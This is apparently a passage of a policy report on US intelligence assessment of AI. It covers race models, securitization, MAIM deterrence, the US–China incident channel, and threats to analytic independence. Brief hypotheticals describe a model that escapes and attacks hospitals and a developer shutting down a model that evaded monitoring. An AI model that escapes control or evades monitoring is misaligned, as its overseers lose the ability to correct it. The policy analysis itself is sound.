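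A duty to record dissent would pose little risk to secrecy, since agencies can usually report that they disagree without revealing a source. But the public version has to include the dissent. The published Iran judgements showed which agencies had less confidence. In October 2002, the CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the secret estimate's caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed. Readers therefore saw more certainty than the analysts had expressed.

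Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult several officials before labelling a model, but not to record their objections. Congress could require the director to send any objection to the intelligence committees and to disclose publicly that one exists. Such a rule would have little effect if the officials were reluctant to disagree with the White House, so it would work best alongside outside review.

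Officials could also plan for secrecy to end. Under the general order on classification, they can choose a date or an event for declassification, and the usual limit is ten years if they can't set an earlier one. Ten years is too long for AI, because by then nobody will be using the same models. Officials could declassify the cryptographic discoveries once the affected systems are replaced, and the Mythos test once the flaws that the model found are fixed.

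## Does treating AI as an intelligence matter feed an arms race?

Critics fear that treating AI as an intelligence matter will feed an arms race. Chinese officials can't read a classified American assessment of their country's AI, but they know that President Trump has ordered more of these assessments, and they may respond by speeding up AI development. American officials could then cite the faster Chinese progress as proof that they were right to worry. Defenders reply that the two countries are competing anyway and will make fewer mistakes if each knows what the other is doing.

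### What is securitization?

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory behind the critics' fear in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They wanted to explain why governments treat some dangers as emergencies and others as matters of ordinary policy. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, notes that road accidents kill many more people than terrorists do, yet only terrorism has led governments to suspend civil rights.

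In securitization theory, a speaker with authority declares that something valuable, such as the state or the economy, faces a threat to its existence. If an audience accepts this, the government can take measures that the normal rules would not allow. Without that acceptance, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

A securitized danger can be real. Some scholars want governments to securitize climate change so that they act on it faster. The usual objection to securitization is that emergency measures bypass the debate and legal limits that constrain ordinary policies.

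The weakest part of the theory is its account of the audience. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, notes that the 1998 book gave only vague criteria for telling when an audience has accepted that something is a threat. It also cites a case in which two audiences disagreed. In 2003, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament.

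### Has NSPM-11 securitized AI?

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 is a good test because it contains the main public order to collect intelligence on foreign AI. Its speaker, the President, clearly has authority, and the threat is to American "national security, economic security, and strategic competitiveness". Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries but doesn't write that the country's survival depends on it, so the memorandum only partly meets this condition.

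It's harder to identify an audience that has accepted the threat. Trump addressed the memorandum to 15 senior officials, who have to carry it out whether or not it persuades them. Congress is a better candidate because it can refuse funding. But the Senate Intelligence Committee had approved a bill with eleven AI sections two weeks before the memorandum, which suggests that many legislators already saw AI as a security matter. The public may be easier to persuade about future systems, such as a machine that can do all human work, than about present ones, such as the chatbots many people have used. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that people accept abstract threats more readily when they have no personal experience to compare them with.

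Most of the measures in NSPM-11 are ordinary. Agencies must buy, test and learn to use AI within existing law and budgets. The closest to exceptional are the classified annex and the order to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. By the 1998 definition, NSPM-11 is therefore a securitizing move that has only partly succeeded.

Later scholars have dropped the requirement for exceptional measures and pay more attention to routine practices. By their standard, the memorandum's standing order to collect intelligence on threatening foreign AI matters more than its rhetoric. Analysts will probably keep categorizing foreign AI as a threat in their daily work long after people have forgotten what the President said.

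### The security dilemma

An arms race can start even if nobody exaggerates the threat. In 1950, the political scientist John Herz described how one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure its purpose is defensive, and they arm too. All of them end up less secure. Herz called this the security dilemma, now a standard term in the study of international relations.

AI is prone to this problem because a model that can find flaws in a country's own networks can also find them in a rival's. Contingency plans are ambiguous too. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that "what one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression." For example, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises the United States to prepare to steal artificial general intelligence (AGI) technology if China gets it first, and to rehearse when and how it might stop China from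 developing it. A Chinese analyst could reasonably read this as preparation for an attack, even though an American planner would call it insurance.

Spying can add to the dilemma. An intruder in a laboratory's network might only want to read the safety tests, but could also copy the model or tamper with its training. The laboratory's owners can't tell what the intruder intends, so they have to assume theft or sabotage.

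### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main ingredients:

- **Capability** is a team's skill at building AI, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
- **Safety** is a number from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions), which each team chooses.
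- **Enmity**, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- **Information** is what the teams know about their own and each other's capability.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone.

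The researchers looked for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice. For two teams, the safety levels are as follows, with a ceiling of 1:

- If neither team knows any capability, including its own, both choose μ ÷ 2*e*.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability ÷ (1 + *e*).
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses the gap between them ÷ *e*.

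Suppose the United States team has a capability of 1.4, the Chinese team has 1.1, and enmity is 1. If both know these numbers, the United States knows that China could score 1.1 by taking no precautions. To stay ahead, it has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose a safety level of 0.7, and the chance of disaster would be 30 per cent.

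If China's capability is only 0.2 and the United States knows this, the United States can take full precautions and still win, so the risk falls to zero. If it didn't know, it would again choose 0.7 and run a needless 30 per cent risk. Knowing the rival's capability therefore raises the risk when the race is close but lowers it when one side is well ahead.

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities, calculated from the model's formulas.

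| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (*e*) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information generally makes the race more dangerous. Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead may gain nothing by cutting corners. But when enmity is low and skill counts for less, as in the bottom row, both teams knowing everything can be safer than each knowing only about itself.

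An intelligence assessment could change the enmity between the two sides as well as what they know. Sharing the facts would cut the risk from the 56 per cent in the bottom row to 42 per cent. If the assessments also convinced both sides that they were bitter enemies, the risk would instead rise to 67 per cent, leaving them worse off than with no assessments.

The model is mainly useful for showing that better information about a rival can do harm even when the information is accurate. Its percentages are not forecasts, because the model has a single winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and because real intelligence is incomplete and often wrong.

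### When does information help?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made room for luck. They added a quantity called decisiveness, *m*, which measures how much a small lead improves the chance of winning:

Chance that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

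With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 30.

In one model of an AI race, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge became the more dangerous of the two above about *m* = 6. Below that, a team gains so little by cutting corners that knowing its rival is close doesn't tempt it much, and both sides are safer when capabilities are public.

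It's unclear which case fits frontier AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when developers know which steps lead to success, such as when they are improving an existing technology. Frontier AI only partly fits that description, because developers still can't predict which abilities a larger model will have. A lead of a few months might still be decisive if AI systems began doing most AI research. CNAS doubts that even AGI would automatically make a country dominant, since the government would have to find valuable uses for it at a reasonable cost.

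The best Chinese models were about six months behind in mid-2026, and a gap that narrow makes information dangerous in a decisive race. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap raises the risk if the two sides are very hostile.

### How can intelligence calm a race?

One argument for more intelligence is that wrong estimates have done damage before. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that by 1961, when Americans learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

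Better intelligence in 1957 might have prevented some of this build-up. But by the time the estimate was corrected in 1961, the missile programme had money and political support, and the United States kept building. By 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

Intelligence has a better record in verifying arms control. In their 1972 missile agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to check on the other. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. Soviet leaders denied the violation for years but admitted it in 1989. Without secret collection, neither government could have trusted the agreements.

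Some Americans reject the comparison with AI. Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that China wants arms control agreements because it is behind and intends to cheat. They think inspectors would have little to count, since the same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They also point out that other countries knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to enforce it.

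Dodge and Hochberg's point about enforcement is strong, because intelligence can reveal cheating but can't make anyone respond to it. Their point about counting is weaker. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, cloud computing and chip-making tools, which would require officials to track all three. If agencies can track chips well enough to enforce export controls, they could probably also check a rough limit on the size of data centres, but they couldn't check a promise about what the chips were doing.

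In the 2013 model, export controls could even make the race safer by widening the leader's advantage, but only if the leader used it to take more precautions. Dodge and Hochberg recommend "going as quickly as possible", which would use up that advantage on going faster instead. The White House argued similarly in its 2025 AI Action Plan. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), the plan cited a "race to achieve global dominance" as a reason to remove regulations. Klare thinks the two directives of June 2026 marked a shift toward more caution.

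### Could spying support deterrence?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a larger role for intelligence agencies. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI. They used "superintelligence" to mean AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that no great power would let a rival build superintelligent AI alone, since the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. A threatened state could sabotage the project, first with covert cyber attacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Each government would know this and hold back. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It depends on intelligence gathering, because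 a state has to detect a dangerous project in time to stop it.

The main objection is that agencies probably couldn't identify dangerous AI projects reliably enough. A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody has defined the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, and satellites can't show what a data centre is training. Suppose one in every 100 large training runs is truly dangerous. If analysts catch 90 per cent of the dangerous runs and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the harmless ones, they will raise about six alarms per 100 runs, about five of them false. A government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, and might start a war.

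The three could reply that nuclear deterrence also survived false alarms, and that clearer rules and inspections would make them rarer. But leaders had strong reasons to wait and check before launching nuclear weapons, whereas sabotage is tempting because it is cheap and deniable. The case for inspections in their proposal is therefore stronger than the case for sabotage.

### How do Chinese scholars read American policy?

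Several Chinese scholars use the language of securitization. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes a "securitization trend" in American AI policy. It predicts that the United States will use the assessments required by NSPM-11 to label foreign technology as risky and to rally allies. That prediction is plausible because the findings are meant to be shared with allies. The paper also predicts that other countries will feel pressure to catch up as American soldiers and intelligence officers adopt AI faster.

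*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In it, Xiao Qian warns that "excessive securitisation" deepens mistrust, and that governments may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao suggests that China and the United States could see losing control of AI as a shared risk, but accepts that verification is difficult and trust is low.

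Xiao's warning about malfunctions is an argument for good intelligence work, because somebody has to tell an accident from an attack. But Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset and makes no similar request of Beijing. Chinese state media and commentators have been less conciliatory than Xiao. Asia Times reports their view that further American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

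Americans may also overestimate China's commitment to AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. If that is right, Americans who assume that China is already racing to build AGI could start the race themselves. Secret intelligence on what Chinese leaders are trying to build would help prevent this mistake.

### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

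The United States and China have begun to talk about AI again. Their officials first met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026.

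In September the United States and China added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

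The channel is still mostly a plan. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that officials need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency.

Intelligence could make a warning channel between the US and China more useful. Suppose Beijing warns that a Chinese company's model has escaped and is attacking American hospitals. Washington would want to know whether this was true or a cover story for a state attack. If American agencies had independent evidence that the company was trying to shut the model down, the President could accept the warning and help. But the Chinese government might hesitate to report an accident if it thought American spies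 would exploit the details. The two governments could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts to exchange, such as the model's name, the time of the accident and the networks affected.

### Cause or description?

Critics who blame intelligence assessments for an arms race need to show that the two countries would have competed less without the assessments.

| Evidence | If assessments cause the race | If they only describe it |
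|---|---|---|
| Timing | Spending and haste increase after leaders read an assessment | They increase beforehand |
| Corrections | Work slows when analysts lower their estimate of the rival | The pace stays the same |
| Access | Organisations that saw the assessment speed up most | Companies that never saw it speed up just as much |
| Internal records | Officials cite it when they approve money or cut tests short | They cite markets or rivals' published models |

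The public evidence on timing suggests that intelligence assessments describe the AI race rather than feed it. China set its 2030 AI target in 2017, and American developers were already competing hard before the 2024 threat assessment. The greatest shock to American policymakers came from a model that DeepSeek had released publicly.

Assessments could still speed up an arms race even if they did not start it. In September 2026 US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, and in November the United States announced tighter chip restrictions. Critics would have good evidence of a cycle if internal US records showed that the accusation led to the restrictions, and Chinese records showed that the restrictions led Beijing to spend more. Neither government has released such records.

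The history of the missile gap suggests a test that outsiders could run without classified information. If US agencies publicly lowered their estimate of Chinese AI, did Congress then spend less, and did developers take longer over safety tests? If neither happened, fear of China had probably not been driving them.

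## Would the assessments be independent of policy?

In the American system, intelligence analysts tell officials what is happening and what might follow from each choice, and the officials decide what to do. Analysts can say that China would probably respond to tighter chip controls by making more of its own chips, but not whether officials should tighten them. Sherman Kent argued in 1949 that analysts should work closely enough with policymakers to know which questions matter, but not so closely that they lose their objectivity.

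The distance between intelligence agencies and policy has shrunk on AI. The official who approves joint assessments now also coordinates AI policy for the White House, and the agencies are buying models from companies whose products they might have to assess.

### Rules against bending analysis

Directive 203, which sets the agencies' probability scale, also requires analysis to be objective and independent of political considerations. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions and explain any change from earlier judgements. The 2004 law that created the Director's post requires an ombudsman, who hears analysts' complaints about political pressure and can start an inquiry. The two congressional intelligence committees can question analysts and their managers.

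In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported to the Senate committee on how the agencies had handled foreign threats to the 2020 election. Some analysts of China had been reluctant to report their findings because they did not want to support Trump administration policies on China that they disagreed with. Analysts of Russia complained that managers had held back their work because political readers disliked it. Work on AI could suffer from both problems. An analyst who wants stricter regulation might overstate a danger, and a manager whose superiors oppose regulation might tone down a warning.

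Zulauf's report shows that an ombudsman can uncover bias, but it came two months after the vote. The Director also chooses the ombudsman, who can advise but can't overrule the Director.

### The Director's second job

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". The task force coordinates the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It will consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

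The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine the federal government's responsibility, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Clayton told the newspaper that the task force would also prevent overregulation that stifles innovation (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026). *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Ashley Gold, 2026) describes a focus on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. This is policy work, and much of it is domestic. Clayton will lead broad discussions of technology and economic policy at home, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

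Gold found that Clayton was mostly well regarded in Washington, where he was praised as "hyper-competent and a problem-solver with good instincts". Lotz and Curi (2026), in *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, report that Trump had been warming to a Director who took the security threats from AI seriously. Trump has called fears about AI's threat to humanity a hoax, so a chief adviser who disagrees even partly could be valuable. Combining the two jobs might also shorten the path from a warning sign to a decision, a path that respondents to the 2026 survey of officials thought the government lacked.

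Clayton has already taken a public position on one of the main policy questions, whether to pause AI development. Shortly before his appointment, he told CNBC that nobody at a White House meeting of AI leaders should think a pause in American development was "a good strategy". An analyst whose evidence strengthened the case for a pause would have to send it up to someone who had already rejected the idea.

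According to MeriTalk, Clayton compared ODNI to a board of directors at his confirmation hearing in July and said it should pull back from running operations because "it's difficult to be both operations and oversight". He was discussing intelligence operations, but coordinating AI policy while assessing AI risk creates the same difficulty. If companies ignored the voluntary commitments that his task force is promoting, his analysts might have to report that his approach had failed.

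In 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz told the congressional Iran-Contra inquiry that he had come to doubt some of the intelligence he received because William Casey, the CIA director, had been deeply involved in the policies it concerned. Shultz wanted intelligence kept separate from policymaking because people who advocate a policy are tempted to select information that favours it.

The 2004 law partly addresses this danger by keeping the Director's post outside the Executive Office of the President and barring the Director from running the CIA or another intelligence agency at the same time. It doesn't mention leading a White House task force. The timing will make the overlap obvious, because Clayton will be responsible for both the task force's report, due in early February 2027, and the annual threat assessment, which ODNI has published in February or March in each of the last three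 years.

Clayton's critics doubted his independence before he took the second job. Senator Warner had called him "very qualified" in June (Axios, *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence*, 2026), but no Democrat voted to confirm him. At the hearing he had avoided saying who won the 2020 presidential election. In *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (2026), Curlee and Feinberg argued in July that ODNI's analytic rigour and political neutrality had declined. Clayton promised in an ODNI statement, *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026), that intelligence work would be "never weaponized for political motives". No public evidence shows that he has altered a judgement about AI.

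### The dismissals of May 2025

His predecessor, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the two heads of the National Intelligence Council after a dispute about Venezuela. In March 2025 Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that applies to invasions by a foreign nation or government, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He claimed that President Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. A council memorandum of 7 April found that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. FBI analysts partly dissented, judging that some Venezuelan officials helped gang members to migrate.

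The memorandum became public on 5 May through a Freedom of Information Act request. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed Michael Collins, the council's acting chairman, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. One of her aides said whistleblowers had accused Collins of political bias and of undermining the incoming administration. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, replied that without evidence to justify the dismissals, staff could only conclude that their jobs depended on analysis that suited the President.

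Emails that The New York Times reported later that month support the critics. While the council was preparing the memorandum, Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked for some rewriting so that nobody could use the document against the Director or the President. Officials may properly ask analysts to reconsider weak evidence or add context, but they shouldn't ask for changes to protect the President from embarrassment. ODNI never published the complaints against Collins, so outsiders can't tell whether they had merit.

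The analysts kept their main conclusion despite Kent's request, and the FBI's disagreement stayed in the text, so the safeguards worked for that document. They did not protect the people responsible for it, and the next council chairman who receives such a request will know what happened to Collins.

### Cuts at ODNI

In August 2025 Gabbard announced a plan to cut ODNI's staff by nearly half by the end of September, which she said would save more than $700 million a year. She also closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a public forecast that appeared every four years and looked about two decades ahead. ODNI rejected the group's draft of the next edition, saying it broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the President's national security priorities.

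The first reason could be valid, but outsiders can't check it because ODNI has not released the draft. The second confuses a forecast with a policy paper. It isn't improper for analysts to forecast that a President's priorities will cause trouble, even if the forecast may be wrong.

The cuts continued under Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator who ran the office until Clayton took over on 3 August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton to take over as DNI on Monday* reports four rounds of layoffs. An official told Axios that Trump wanted Pulte to wind the office down "as much as possible". Just Security's *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants* notes that Pulte had no known background in intelligence and argues that his appointment suggested the office might now serve a more political function.

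Supporters of the cuts can reply that ODNI had grown into a layer of management that duplicated other agencies' work. Clayton told senators it should stay "fairly lean". When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked him to restore the centres that Gabbard had merged, including those for cyber threats and biosecurity, he promised only to assess whether they needed more resources.

A small office can be independent, as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was for decades. But the government has lost a group whose job was to look 20 years ahead, and many of the most serious questions about AI are long-range. The other agencies mostly work on nearer-term problems for their own departments.

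### Agencies as customers

In NSPM-11, the White House told agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Agencies had until 3 October 2026 to revise their buying procedures so they could bring in new models from several companies quickly. An agency that judged one of these models dangerous would be criticising a tool it had been ordered to give its own staff.

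An agency that depends on an AI product has a strong reason to find its faults, as an airline does with an engine, so dependence doesn't always make the agency too lenient. But an airline would rather repair an engine quietly than ground its fleet. An agency could likewise be frank with its supplier and much less frank in an assessment that other departments and Congress would read.

Buying from several companies reduces the problem, because an agency can more easily criticise one supplier if it has others. It would help less if every leading model had the same fault.

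Section 3(b) of NSPM-11 creates a different conflict. It directs the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that national security staff depend on. The agency heads can end a contract because the company has failed to perform or for the government's convenience. The rule also covers subcontractors.

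That policy has an obvious military purpose, since a military doesn't want a supplier to switch off a system during a battle. But it could also apply to a developer that wanted to shut down a model because it had evaded monitoring. The agency using the model would then have to decide whether the danger justified losing it.

Agency heads can waive section 3(b) for up to a year, including for testing and for sharing intelligence about threats. An agency could therefore keep studying a company's models after ending its other business with the company. But the official granting the waiver would have authority over the company's contracts, and the company would know this when deciding what to disclose.

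### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes section 3(b) as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The best-known case is Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" and argued that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military action.

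Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. He also said that the government could legally buy records and use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of any American's life, so a ban on unlawful surveillance would not be enough. Nguyen and Horowitz describe a legal battle between Anthropic and the government. Horowitz asks what the country gains by losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

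The Pentagon had a good argument that a company shouldn't be able to veto a lawful operation halfway through, and the government was free to choose another supplier. Calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk was harder to justify, because the term suggests that its products are unsafe, while the public quarrel was about contract terms. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was still using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

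Part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over whether frontier models were reliable enough to control weapons, which is the kind of question an assessment should settle. If intelligence analysts had studied it and found the models not reliable enough, their finding would have supported Anthropic against the Pentagon, which employs many of them. A favourable finding would have helped the Pentagon, and outsiders would have had good reason to wonder whether the analysts had felt free to conclude otherwise.

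### Do the alternatives have cleaner interests?

| Who judges | What it wants | How that could distort a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Fast access to models, a larger budget, the President's confidence | Playing down faults in its own tools, or exaggerating foreign threats |
| Commerce Department | Sales and prestige for American companies | Flattering American models and disparaging Chinese ones |
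| AI developer | Revenue, reputation and light regulation | Hiding bad results, or advertising a dangerous ability as a sign of power |
| Outside evaluator | Continued access to unreleased models | Softening or omitting findings that a company dislikes |

The Commerce Department promotes the industry that its testers at CAISI evaluate, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has done both jobs. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, he signed the letter that led Anthropic to take down two models in June 2026. The following week he led talks on the sidelines of the G7 summit about expanding access to advanced AI. CAISI's published findings in favour of Chinese models suggest that this conflict of interest has not determined its test results, but the conflict could affect which results it publishes.

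Companies that assess themselves have the best evidence, but they also stand to lose the most from it. They have more influence over policy than almost anyone else. Lawfare recounts reports that Trump withdrew an order on AI and cyber security at the last minute at the urging of David Sacks, who claimed to speak for industry.

An independent evaluator has no product to sell, but a company that dislikes the evaluator's report can refuse it access next time. Even an honest evaluator may have to agree to limits on what it publishes, as METR did for its report on Anthropic.

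None of the four is neutral, but their interests differ. If the NSA, CAISI and an outside evaluator each tested a model separately and found the same danger, a shared bias would be an unlikely explanation. Agreement among three offices that all answer to the White House would be less persuasive.

### How could a reader tell?

Political pressure makes a report less informative even when the report is correct. Suppose a reader thinks a danger is equally likely to be high or low. Analysts in an independent office make mistakes, so they call the danger low 80 per cent of the time when it is low and 20 per cent of the time when it is high. A reader who sees their verdict of "low" should be 80 per cent sure the danger is low. If political pressure raises those rates to 95 and 70 per cent, the reader should be only 58 per cent sure. A verdict of "high" under pressure would be slightly more convincing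 than one from the independent office, at 86 per cent against 80, because the analysts would have reached it despite the pressure.

Agencies could leave evidence of how they reached a judgement, since readers can't see the pressure directly. They could publish their questions before starting work, much as CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 in advance, so that nobody could quietly drop a question when the answer became awkward. Agencies could also send the congressional committees a record of every substantial change that a political appointee requested, with the reason. Kent's emails and the White House's comments on Rod Schoonover's climate statement provided such a record, but only because someone made them public. Published dissents would also help if agencies with different interests wrote them.

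Clayton could leave the approval of AI assessments to his deputy and the council's chairman while he leads the task force. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest with almost no downside, though both officials would still work for him. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on Iraq's weapons addressed the same problem. It recommended that the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which approves Britain's joint assessments, be "demonstrably beyond influence" and probably in his last post, where he would have less reason to please ministers because he could not hope for another promotion.

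Congress could give the council's chairman a fixed term and require the Director to explain any early removal, but what has happened to inspectors general suggests that this would protect the chairman only modestly. The law requires a President to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025 without doing so, and a federal judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

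An agency may be a customer of the developers it assesses, so it could list its contracts with them and say whether it had threatened to end any. Over several years, readers could also check whether its errors tended to favour the administration's policy. If errors were independent and equally likely to favour or hurt that policy, the chance of ten in a row favouring it would be about one in a thousand. Such a pattern would not prove interference, since one mistaken assumption can cause several errors, but it would justify an inquiry.

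Most of these measures depend on Congress being able to get information, and a recent order makes that harder. Crowell & Moring report that on 20 November 2026 Trump directed all federal contractors to notify the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work or communications with the executive branch, and to withhold any communications that officials decide are privileged. Nearly all the leading AI developers are federal contractors. If a committee asked a developer whether an agency had ignored its warning about a model, the White House would learn of the request immediately and could tell the developer to withhold the warning.
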